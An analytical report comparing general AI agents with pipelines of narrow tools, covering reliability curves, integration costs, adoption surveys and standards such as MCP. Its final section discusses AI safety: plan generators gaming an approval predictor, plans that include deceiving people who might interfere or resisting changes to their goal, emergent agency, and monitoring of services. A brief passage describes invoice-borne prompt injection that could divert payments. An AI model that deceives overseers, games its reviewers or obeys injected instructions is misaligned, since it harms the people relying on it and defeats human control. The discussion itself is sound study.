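By 2026 Ord had concluded that the chance of failure declines as a task goes on, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, allows for this:

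probability of success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's original model. When κ is below 1, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. In an analysis that Zhao cites, Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The curves for these values differ greatly even when they all have a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| κ | Longest task with 80% success | Success on a 20-hour task | Success on a 40-hour task |
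|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant chance of failure) | 3.2 hours | 25% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 27% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 35% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.5 hours | 41% | 31% |

Success rates inside OpenAI also decline gently as tasks get longer. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If the chance of failure were constant for each hour of work, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so the October rate for the longer tasks would have been about 21% instead of 35%. But researchers choose what to delegate and may choose long tasks more carefully. Their choices also changed over the year, which could explain some of the improvement.

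### Why the curve can't explain the failures

A gentle decline in success on longer tasks doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent always fails 15% of tasks, whatever their length. On the rest, it has a constant failure rate, so its chance of success halves with every 10 hours of task length. Its 50% horizon would be 7.7 hours and its 80% horizon 52 minutes, a ratio of nearly 9, even though its failure rate wouldn't decline during any task. Zhao proves more generally that whenever β is 1 or less, a curve of METR's form could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, if the rate differs from one task to another.

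Zhao shows that repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether failure rates are constant. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and the mix of rates is the same at every task length, then succeeding four times in a row at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task four times as long. The horizon for four successes should then be a quarter of the ordinary one. In measurements Zhao cites, it is about 1/2.3 to 1/2.4 of the ordinary one, so repeated attempts have the same outcome more often than constant rates would predict.

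Zhao can't tell from these data whether the chance of failure rises as an agent works or human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. The second explanation is quite plausible, because METR estimates that only 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

The answer would affect the argument about agents. If agents lost track of earlier information as it piled up, their chance of failure would probably rise during a task. If they mostly failed at steps they lacked the skill for, that chance would depend on where those steps came. Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths, but METR's data don't include such tests.

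### What recovery changes

In Ord's model, the first serious error ends the attempt. Real agents can notice an error and go back. Suppose an agent makes errors that would ruin the result at a constant rate of λ per hour of human work, and corrects a share r of them in time. Its chance of success on a task of length t is

e^(−λ(1−r)t)

and its 50% horizon is ln 2 / (λ(1−r)). Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the horizon five times as long, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it again. Modest progress in correcting errors could therefore produce much of the growth in horizons, even if agents made just as many errors as before. The 80% horizon would still be about a third of the 50% horizon, because recovery at a fixed rate changes the speed of the decline and not its shape.

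Kwa and colleagues saw some of this in transcripts of failed attempts. GPT-4 often repeated an action that had already failed, while the newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes.

A fixed sequence of narrow tools can return to an earlier step to correct an error only where its designer has allowed for it, while an agent can decide to go back at any point. The more a job depends on recovering from errors, the stronger the case for an agent, provided that something reveals those errors. In software, a failed test often does, but in the kitchen claim there may be no such signal.

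### Skill, context, order and surprise

A long project can fail because an agent loses context, does things in the wrong order, ignores something unexpected or lacks the skill for one of the steps. Only the first three causes support the argument that valuable work needs a system that plans across the whole workflow.

The freelance projects suggest that agents fail mostly because they lack particular skills. Success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and if anything rises slightly. If agents failed mainly by losing track of what they were doing, they should have done worse on longer projects. The models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. This evidence is limited, because GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 15 projects, and some projects take people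 a long time because the work is slow, not because it involves many dependent decisions. But the center's examples also fit this explanation. Fable 5's engagement ring, for instance, was much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were crudely made.

OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven in research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

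METR's data on repeated attempts are more ambiguous. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all succeed less than 2% of the time. Random slips can't explain this pattern, but either a missing skill or a planning mistake that the agent makes every time could, such as never asking for information it needs.

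Some direct evidence supports the planning explanation. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to search for relevant information. That describes the kitchen claim well, though they studied models from 2025 and earlier.

METR's November update added a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Faisal reports that the staff judged none of the designs good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. The models fell short at only one step, but that step required deciding what is worth doing, which a coordinator must do throughout a workflow. Adding more narrow tools wouldn't supply that skill, and neither would adding an agent that plans but judges badly.

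Overall, these results suggest that missing skills account for many of the failures on paid projects. That weakens the argument for agents when a specialized tool could provide the missing skill, such as 3D modeling. The argument is stronger for work with poor feedback, where the hard part is noticing what to ask.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests use tasks that are better defined than ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results against clear criteria. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project may need much less time. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

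The office and freelance tests have similar limits. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, and concludes that high scores would not imply full automation of the professions they cover, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. In TheAgentCompany, an agent must deal with colleagues, but they are simulated and have no history with it. By contrast, an experienced claims handler knows which contractors write careful notes and which exclusions the company rarely enforces, and may never have written any of it down.

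Figures from real work suggest that these omissions matter a great deal. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the longest real tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. The estimates, which Faisal also reports, are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

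The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam extrapolated the horizons from a general index of AI ability, not from METR's measurements of the same models. Employees may also assign tasks that nobody could complete as stated. If more than a fifth of tasks were impossible in this way, an agent couldn't reach 80% success on tasks of any length. Still, even if the gap were a tenth as large, an agent that handles hours of tidy work could be trusted only with much shorter ordinary tasks.

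### A comparison nobody has made in these tests

None of these tests compares a general agent with a pipeline of narrow tools on the same workflow. *Is Bash All You Need?* compares different ways of connecting an agent to its tools, and *TheMCPCompany* (2025) gives general agents a large set of task-specific tools in the simulated software firm. In both, an agent is always in charge. The experiments on single agents and teams and those on speech translation compare designs more directly, but none includes a fixed pipeline for a whole office job.

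A useful test would give both systems the same insurance claims and the same underlying model, so that a difference in skill couldn't decide the result. Some claims would be routine, and others would contain something like the plumber's note. Evaluators would compare each system's payments with those set by experienced handlers who had fully investigated the claims. They would also have to record the hours engineers spent building and repairing each system, since a pipeline that matched the agent's accuracy could still be the worse purchase if every new form took another month of work.

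## What does integration cost firms, and is AI lowering it?

Few firms publish the cost of fitting a new machine into their work, but AT&T's replacement of telephone operators with machines is unusually well documented. Almon Strowger invented a machine for connecting telephone calls in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, didn't replace its last local operators until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why the change took so long.

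### Ninety years to replace an operator

Strowger's machine was a narrow tool that did one step of a call, switching, which meant connecting the caller's line to the line the caller wanted. Operators did this by plugging wires into a switchboard, but they also found out whom the caller wanted, helped people who didn't know how to reach a number, dealt with bad connections, timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, prices and accounts assuming an operator would be there.

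AT&T was well placed to automate. It was the largest firm in the country, had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, so it didn't depend on outside suppliers. It also had a strong reason to automate, because manual service became slower and more expensive as cities grew. A network with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. By the 1920s operators made up over half of AT&T's workforce, and in a 1930 memo the company projected that it would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators.

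Part of the delay was technical. In tests in the early 1900s, automatic equipment saved little money and gave no better service than operators. The equipment took about another decade to match operators on speed and errors. In 1917, AT&T began recommending automatic switching for large cities and expected it to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80%.

Many of the other changes had little to do with the switch itself. Callers in large cities used to ask for an exchange by name and then give four digits, but a dial had only numbers. AT&T solved this by printing letters on the dial, so people could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. Customers needed new telephones and directories, and they had to learn to dial, which AT&T taught through newspapers, radio and movie previews. Some were annoyed at having to do the operator's work. The exchanges needed new wiring, sometimes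 new buildings, and new ways to handle emergency calls and requests for information. Because AT&T was replacing wages with equipment, it had to change its cost accounting, and it needed regulators' approval to change its prices.

AT&T eventually developed a standard procedure for converting exchanges, but each conversion still took two to three years. By 1940, 60% of its telephones had automatic service. In cities of up to 100,000 people, conversion reduced the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%. The number of clerks, mechanics, managers and inspectors grew, so some of the operators' work had moved to other people.

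AT&T automated large cities first. By 1940, it had at least partly converted 98% of the 50 largest cities in the data, but only 7% of those outside the top 500. Much of the cost of conversion was fixed, but automation saved far more in a large city because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers.

Regulation, the Depression and the Second World War also affected the pace of automation. AT&T's private monopoly can't be the whole explanation, because Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991, both under state-owned services.

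A machine that could do an operator's entire job would have avoided some of these changes. If it had understood spoken requests, customers could have kept their old telephones and habits. General agents have an advantage here because they may be able to fill the place a person leaves, whereas a firm that installs a narrow tool has to reassign the person's other duties. Even with such a machine, AT&T would have had to replace its equipment, change its accounts and persuade its regulators.

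### When automating one task makes things worse

Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an integral task, meaning that so many other tasks depend on it that a firm can't profitably automate it without changing them too. Many technologies don't require such changes. Farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly because they didn't have to farm very differently to use it, and a robot that scans grocery shelves for missing products can work without changes to the checkout.

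In their model, a firm has several activities. Each consists of a task of its own and the integral task, which all the activities share. Automating either task saves money, but there is a penalty if a machine does one and a person does the other. In slightly simplified form, the cost of an activity is

1 − s × (number of its two tasks that are automated) + b × (1 if only one of them is automated, otherwise 0)

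Here s is the saving from each automated task and b is the penalty for the mismatch. Suppose a firm has four activities, with s = 0.15 and b = 0.20.

| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity | Number of tasks to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0 |
| The integral task only | 1.05 | 1 |
| The other four tasks only | 1.05 | 4 |
| Everything | 0.70 | 5 |

Automating everything saves 30%, but automating the integral task alone raises costs, even if the machine is free. This happens whenever b is greater than s. A manager who tried the machine by itself would reject it, and a small firm might never sell enough to pay for automating all five tasks.

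AI could make the most difference by lowering the penalty b. If better connections reduced it from 0.20 to 0.05, automating the integral task alone would lower the cost of each activity to 0.90, and the firm could automate gradually. Firms can adopt narrow tools much more easily when mixing them with people and older software costs little.

### Better predictions, worse coordination

Sometimes the mismatch happens because the tool is better than what it replaced. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models a firm with two decision-makers. The first has to make the right choice for the circumstances, and the second has to make a choice that fits the first decision-maker's.

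Suppose an insurer's adjuster decides what kind of crew a damaged house needs, and a scheduler books the crew. Most water damage needs a drying crew, so the adjuster asks for one, and the scheduler books it without checking. Then the insurer buys an AI tool that recognizes when a house needs an electrician instead. The adjuster's decisions are now better but also more varied. Unless somebody tells the scheduler, a drying crew still goes to a house that needs an electrician.

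The firm's return is

R = m × (α × F + γ × S) + (1 − m) × β × F × S

F is 1 if the first decision is right and 0 if it is wrong, and S is 1 if the second decision fits the first. The degree of modularity, m, runs from 0 to 1. In a fully modular firm, getting the first decision right is worth α and getting the second right is worth γ, even if the other goes wrong. In a firm where the decisions depend on each other, getting both right is worth β. Because β is greater than α + γ, a modular firm earns less than it could when both decisions are right.

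Without AI, the first decision-maker always picks the usual choice, which is right with probability ρ. With AI, the first decision is always right. A message to the second decision-maker costs c and is needed only when the first decision differs from the usual choice. The numbers below use ρ = 0.6, α = 5, γ = 3, β = 10 and c = 1.

| | Fully modular firm (m = 1) | Non-modular firm (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|
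| No AI | ρα + γ = 6.0 | ρβ = 6.0 |
| AI without messages | α + ργ = 6.8 | ρβ = 6.0 |
| AI with messages | α + γ − (1 − ρ)c = 7.6 | β − (1 − ρ)c = 9.6 |

Without messages, the non-modular firm gains nothing from a perfect tool. The tool corrects the first decision in 40% of cases, but each time the second decision no longer fits. The modular firm gains a little, but only because α is greater than γ. If the two values were swapped, AI would reduce the modular firm's return from 6.8 to 6.0. Once messages are possible, the non-modular firm gains the most.

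Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the difference with two retailers. If Amazon recommends a product that isn't the customer's best match, the customer may still buy it because it is in stock and convenient. Stitch Fix sends people clothes it chooses for them, so if the choice is wrong, having the item in stock has no value.

The model can also be used to estimate roughly what a single agent would add. Connecting the two decisions raises the non-modular firm's return from 6.0 to 9.6. An agent that made both decisions would need no messages, which would raise the return to 10. In this example, most of the gain comes from passing on information, which separate tools can do. But the model assumes that the first decision-maker knows when to send a message and that the second understands it. In the kitchen claim, the form reader had no way of knowing that anyone needed the plumber's remark.

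Messages also don't help when people want different things. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb consider an AI system, built by other researchers, that predicted heart attacks in emergency patients better than doctors did. A hospital can give a patient a stress test, which is cheap but less accurate, or go directly to catheterization, an invasive procedure that also allows treatment. Using illustrative costs and benefits, the paper shows that doctors and administrators both prefer to start with a stress test when a patient's risk is 15%. If better prediction identifies a group with a 50% risk, doctors still prefer the stress test, but administrators prefer to go directly to catheterization.

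The administrators could stop offering stress tests, but the doctors might resist. A hospital that expected this conflict might not adopt the system. The same disagreement would arise with an agent that coordinated the whole emergency department, because somebody would still have to decide whose costs it should count.

### What happened to firms that adopted AI

The best large-scale evidence on how adopting AI affects firms comes from American factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers, covering the years 2017 and 2021. They found that productivity fell at first. Plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for many other differences between plants.

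They estimated a much larger loss, of about 44%, when they used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of AI from other causes. That figure applies only to plants that were on the margin of adopting AI, and they don't consider it representative of firms that were already well prepared.

The losses went beyond an accounting effect. Plants that used AI held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Unfinished goods build up when one step isn't ready for what the previous step has produced, so the larger stock fits a problem with hand-offs. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well before.

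Firms that adopted AI early and survived grew faster later, on average. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labor productivity between 2017 and 2021. The researchers call the pattern a J-curve, because performance dips before it rises. They couldn't observe when each plant adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts.

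These plants used the AI of 2017 and 2021, before language models were in general use, and factories have physical machinery that insurers don't. The dip also combines integration costs with the costs of learning, bad purchases and tools that didn't work. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), by the same team, found that plants with cloud computing were more likely to use AI, while older on-premises systems showed no such link. This is consistent with old systems being expensive to connect, but plants with modern systems may also be better managed.

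Integration costs are easier to see with an older technology, electronic medical records. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of American hospitals that adopted them. Costs fell after several years at hospitals in cities with many health IT workers. Hospitals without that local expertise saw little benefit and still had substantially higher costs six years later. Both groups adopted the same kind of technology, so much of the difference probably came from how hard it was to make it work with everything else. If AI can now supply some of that expertise, hospitals and firms far from a large city may benefit the most.

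### What the surveys count

The Census Bureau's survey found that 25.0% of American businesses now use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use was between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Figures from before November 2025 are lower partly because the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and then began to ask about AI in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% used AI in October, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

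These figures are weak evidence about integration costs, because a business counts as a user if one employee writes advertisements with a chatbot. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57% of firms that use AI apply it in only one to three business functions, and that two-thirds use it only to help people with tasks. Most firms that have replaced tasks with AI have replaced only a few. Much of this use requires no connection to other software, since a person copies the text in and out.

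German statistics come closer to measuring integrated use of AI. Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) reports that 37% of businesses with at least 10 people use AI. Only 27% of those users, or about 10% of all the businesses, apply it to automating workflows or decisions. Among users with at least 250 people, the share is 44%. Larger firms can spread an integration cost over more work, as AT&T did in its larger cities, but they also have more technical staff, which may also explain their higher share.

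Most firms have not yet seen much financial benefit from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of their firms used AI, 89% of the executives said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

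In August 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey published *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people at organizations of all sizes. 37% of respondents said AI had contributed at least something to operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. The share whose organizations were using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44% over that year, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

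High integration costs could explain why individual gains don't become profits, but there are other possible explanations. Employees may keep the time they save, competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers, or the tools may not be good enough. One in five respondents said the running cost of AI had limited its use. An insurer still rebuilding its claims process might also report no profit this year from a project that will pay off later. And a firm that reports a profit may still have spent a great deal on integration.

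McKinsey's survey also found that nearly three-quarters of the most successful users had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. That is what one would expect from AT&T's history. But the successful group had only 92 respondents, profitable firms can better afford a redesign, and McKinsey sells advice on workflow redesign.

In a survey reported by Euronews (2026), 6.38% of European businesses with 50 to 249 employees gave technical problems, such as incompatibility with existing systems, as a reason for not using AI. More gave a lack of expertise (10.51%), and fewer gave cost (5.67%).

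The figures look small because most businesses were never asked the question. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry reports in *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* that only 11.1% of EU businesses had considered AI and rejected it in 2025, so incompatibility is a fairly common reason among those that did. About 70% of them cited a lack of expertise. However, the statistics leave out the financial sector, and the firms that rejected AI don't include those that adopted it and paid a lot for integration.

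### Fewer connections to build

Two shared standards are meant to make the connections themselves cheaper. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An application retrieves a list of a tool's functions, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs. The AI model picks a function, the application calls it, and the tool returns a result. Google released Agent2Agent in April 2025 for connections between agents. Each agent publishes a description of its skills, and other agents can send it tasks and follow their progress.

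With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one adapter, instead of every application needing its own connector for every tool. An insurer with 6 AI applications and 20 tools would need 6 + 20 = 26 adapters rather than 6 × 20 = 120 connectors.

If the insurer has a single coordinator, it needs 21 adapters instead of 20 connectors, so the count hardly changes. But it no longer has to build them all itself, because the company that sells a repair-estimating tool can write one adapter for all its customers. If 1,000 insurers used the same 20 tools, the industry would need 1,020 adapters instead of 20,000 connectors. The standards therefore help most with widely used products and least with old in-house systems that only one insurer has.

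A standard also can't guarantee that a term has the same meaning in two tools. Suppose the form reader returns 3 March as the "date of loss", meaning the day the customer found the water, but the policy checker needs the day the damage began. Both tools can follow the protocol and the insurer will still pay a claim that its policy excludes. A language model may detect the mismatch if the tools' descriptions are precise, which older software could not have done, but somebody has to know that the distinction matters and write it into those descriptions.

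It is hard to say how much money the standards have saved. The number of published adapters is poor evidence, because an adapter takes little work to write and may have no users. A good measurement would compare the hours that similar firms spent connecting the same tools, and repairing those connections over the following year, with and without a standard.

### Connectors that AI writes and screens that it reads

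AI can also do the integration work, as Drexler expected when he proposed services that build services. A coding agent can read the documentation of two programs, write code that translates data between them, run it on sample records and correct it until the tests pass. Current AI is well suited to this work because a computer can check most of the result.

There is some evidence that this has changed what firms do. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. The figure was 41% in technology companies and 19% in insurance, where only 40 people answered.

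This suggests that writing software has become much cheaper for many firms, and connectors are software. But a firm needed only one canceled purchase to be counted, and Tinkoff and colleagues don't report whether the home-made replacements worked or what they cost to maintain. Software a firm builds itself may fit its other systems better than a purchased product, which would reduce integration costs, but the firm is then responsible for repairing that software whenever one of those systems changes.

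The other approach avoids connectors by having an agent use software through the screens made for people. The agent looks at an image of the screen, chooses where to click or what to type, and then looks at the result. An insurer with a thirty-year-old claims system could have an agent use the same screens as its staff. This can save a large integration cost, but it makes each claim slower and more expensive to handle, because the agent has to process a new image after every few actions. It is also less reliable than a good connector if a button moves or a warning covers part of the screen. In the Remote Labor Index, agents struggled with many professional programs.

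How much these methods can save depends on how much of the work is technical. Suppose an insurer needs 100 days to automate a new kind of claim. Connections and data formats take 40 days, and permissions, testing with real claims, legal review and changes to people's jobs take the other 60. If AI reduces the technical work by 90%, the project takes 64 days. If each day costs $1,000 and automation saves $5 per claim, the insurer would need 12,800 claims to recover its costs instead of 20,000. More kinds of claim would then be worth automating, much as AT&T reached smaller towns when its equipment improved, but people would still handle the rarest kinds.

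### Costs that remain, for tools and for agents

The 60 days in that example are invented, but the kinds of work are real, and an insurer that buys a single agent also has to do most of that work.

Permissions may even be harder to set for an agent. A form reader needs access to one invoice, while an agent that handles the whole claim needs to read the policy and the customer's history, contact the plumber and perhaps send money. A mistake or an attack could do more damage, so the insurer's security staff have more to check. Hidden instructions in an invoice could make a form reader return a wrong total, but they could make an agent with access to payments send money to a thief. The insurer can limit the agent by requiring a person to approve each payment, but that brings back the cost of a human check. AI can help draft and test the access rules, but somebody with the authority to accept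 the risk still has to approve them.

Liability also remains when the code becomes cheaper. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the customer will hold the insurer responsible, whichever system made the decision. With five suppliers, the insurer may have to work out whose tool caused the error and whether the contract covers it. With a single agent, the insurer knows which supplier to call but may find it harder to work out what went wrong, because there may be no record of separate decisions. Legal review takes time in both cases, and there is more to review when a system makes more decisions by itself.

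The handler's unwritten knowledge is a larger problem for an agent than for most narrow tools. An agent that decides whether to phone a plumber needs to know which plumbers write careful notes, while a tool that reads totals doesn't. It can learn part of this from old files, and it can ask experienced staff, which may be cheaper than having engineers interview them and write rules. But people don't always know why they became suspicious of a claim, and those who expect the agent to replace them have little reason to help.

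An agent's clearest advantage is that it reduces the need to redesign work. Because it can take over a whole job, the insurer can begin without changing its forms, its departments or the order of the steps, which avoids much of what AT&T had to do. This advantage may be temporary. Agrawal and colleagues' model and McKinsey's survey both suggest that the largest gains go to firms that change how their decisions fit together, and an agent that works inside the old process misses those gains. For instance, the insurer could ask every customer with water damage when they first noticed a leak. Far fewer claims would then depend on a remark on page four, whichever kind of system handled them. But the insurer would need a new form, approval from its lawyers, and a rule for customers who don't remember.

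## Is a well-joined set of services itself an agent?

If AI keeps making tools cheaper to connect, an insurer may eventually be able to use a form reader, a policy checker and an estimator together as smoothly as it would use a single agent. The companies that sell narrow tools would earn money that might otherwise go to the developers of agents. But a set of tools that notices the plumber's remark, decides to phone the plumber and changes the plan for the claim is doing what an agent does. Lower coordination costs may therefore change how firms build planning systems without giving them a reason to build fewer of them.

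### A chief executive in four modules

Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with four systems. The first predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings. The second generates plans that the first predicts will earn a lot. The third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and the fourth splits the chosen plan into sub-tasks for further systems.

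Suppose the company is an insurer and the second system produces these plans, with invented figures.

| Plan | Predicted extra earnings | Predicted chance that the judges approve |
|---|---|---|
| Delay doubtful claims until customers give up | $60 million | 10% |
| Start selling pet insurance | $30 million | 95% |
| Raise all premiums by 1% | $20 million | 90% |

If the insurer requires an 80% chance of approval, it will start selling pet insurance, and the fourth system will assign the work. No single system has the goal of maximizing earnings within the law. The first only makes forecasts, and the third would work equally well for a charity. Together, though, the systems choose the insurer's actions based on their predicted effect on earnings.

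That is enough for Carlsmith to count the whole as an agentic planner. Under his definition, a system qualifies if it comes close enough to choosing actions by their outcomes that we can predict its behavior on that basis. The definition doesn't require any particular algorithm, and it explicitly allows a planner to consist of parts that don't plan. Anyone who knew this insurer's aim, forecasts and approval rule could predict the move into pet insurance without knowing how the modules divided the work. But a language model that writes a business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it chooses its words to promote some objective of its own. The four-module company is planning because it uses the plans to decide what to do, as its designers intended.

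To forecast long-term earnings well, the first module would have to model competitors, regulators and customers, so the combination could also have strategic awareness. In a similar combination for the flooded kitchen claim, one service could list possible next steps, another could predict which would most improve the accuracy of the payment, and a third could carry out that step. This combination would also be planning, but its model of the world would need to cover little beyond the claim.

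The third module is a weaker safeguard than it looks because it predicts whether the judges would approve a plan, not whether the plan is legal. If developers trained the plan generator to satisfy the third module as well as the first, the generator could get better at finding plans whose harms the judges would overlook.

### How a system of services differs from one agent

Drexler rejects the assumption that a system of highly capable AI services must behave as a single agent. He starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some numerical score for outcomes. An individual service can easily meet the theorem's conditions; for example, a system that acts only once can't contradict itself. But a group of agents can be inconsistent as a whole even if each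 agent is consistent.

Majority voting gives a simple example. Suppose three services review plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can represent the group's preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

This shows that combining capable services doesn't necessarily produce one agent. Carlsmith's company may still be one, since its designers connected the modules to raise a single measure of success. Drexler accepts that combined services could behave like a unified AGI agent.

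His practical argument is more useful. Separate services give an insurer ways to keep control besides competing proposals and independent reviews. It can test the earnings forecaster on past results before connecting it to anything. It can also limit what a part knows, so that the part can't pass on the missing information even if the parts communicate in vectors nobody can read. Drexler adds that the insurer could monitor which services the system calls. If a system for kitchen claims started requesting political lobbying services, its owner would have reason to stop it even without understanding its reasoning.

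Some of these checks make coordination harder. The easiest way to make sure the plumber's remark reaches the policy checker is to give every part access to the whole file, but that gives up most of the control over what information each part receives.

Drexler also expected harmful interactions among services to be routine, and warned that agent-like behavior could emerge without anyone intending it, as it did when evolution produced powerful agents from simpler creatures. Suppose an insurer keeps replacing its services and always keeps the versions that reduce payouts. After many rounds, the form reader may start to leave out details that help customers and the letter writer may start to discourage appeals, even though nobody told the system to refuse valid claims. Testing each service against its own standard could miss the pattern. Drexler called for research on how to design stable and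 transparent systems, and for separate research that treats the whole system as a possible agent and looks for such behavior. Carlsmith also mentions that interacting modules could produce unplanned agency.

### A plan maker and a plan executor

In a 2019 online discussion of Shah's summary of Drexler's report, the computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that AGI agents would need the conceptual breakthroughs Drexler expected. He asked why somebody couldn't simply connect a few services to make such an agent.

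Shah replied that it was unclear where the long-term aim would come from. He imagined a plan maker that thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and a plan executor that takes an unfinished plan and carries out its next step. Both have short, bounded tasks. Shah thought the combination could be generally intelligent without developing the subgoals that worry safety researchers, such as gaining resources or deceiving people. Those subgoals are useful for almost any long-term aim.

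Dai asked Shah to suppose that someone requested a plan to cure cancer. The hour limits how long the plan maker works, but the plan can cover decades. The limit would not stop the plan maker from proposing to deceive anyone who might interfere, or even from proposing a cure that caused human extinction. Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals would still exist, but "one level up", in the plan and not in the service that wrote it.

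He still thought they would be easier to deal with there, though he found it hard to say why. One reason he gave was that more safety checks remain possible. A person can read the plan before anything happens, and another service can predict whether people would approve of it. The user's request also sets the aim, so the user can change it. An agent trained as a whole toward one long-term goal might be too opaque for people to see its plans, and might resist attempts to change the goal.

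Dai expected somebody in a hurry to remove these checks, for example by having the plan maker write for machines instead of people. Shah answered that if the checks were easy enough to include, they might become standard practice, and developers would gain little by leaving them out. Dai also doubted that reviewing services would work where people most needed them, because a narrow system would have few past examples to learn from when predicting how disruptive a new technology will be. A general reasoner might manage this, but its users would then have to know whether they could trust it.

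Dai was right that bounded parts don't guarantee a bounded whole. Whether people keep doing the checks depends largely on how long they take. In the kitchen claim, a handler can read "phone the plumber before estimating the damage" in seconds. Checking a plan for a whole company could take weeks, and a competitor that skipped the check would save that time.

Reading the plan also helps only if the executor follows it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They also warn that when planners, executors and evaluators work together, important information can be lost before anyone sees a result. An insurer would therefore need to compare the executor's actions with the plan. Another narrow tool could do this well if the plan is specific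 enough.

### Who coordinates?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo expects companies to replace human coordinators for the sake of efficiency. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another system carries it out. The company may then combine its narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

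Carlsmith expects the same pressure but adds that a person's part in the process matters only if it meaningfully constrains what the system does. If a reviewer approves everything, replacing them with software may make no difference.

Ngo worries more specifically about training. A translation service can learn from examples that each take seconds, so nothing in its training rewards it for affecting what happens later. A coordinator that carries out a complex plan would probably need training on very long tasks, which could teach it to use the other services to pursue long-term results. The coordinator might therefore be the most dangerous part of a system of narrow tools.

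Ngo guessed that Drexler would propose building the coordinator out of bounded services too, and Drexler's later idea of short planning tasks does roughly that. They would then disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete with one trained on the whole job. The cost of joining tools therefore matters for safety even if every firm uses services, because the same question recurs inside the coordinator.

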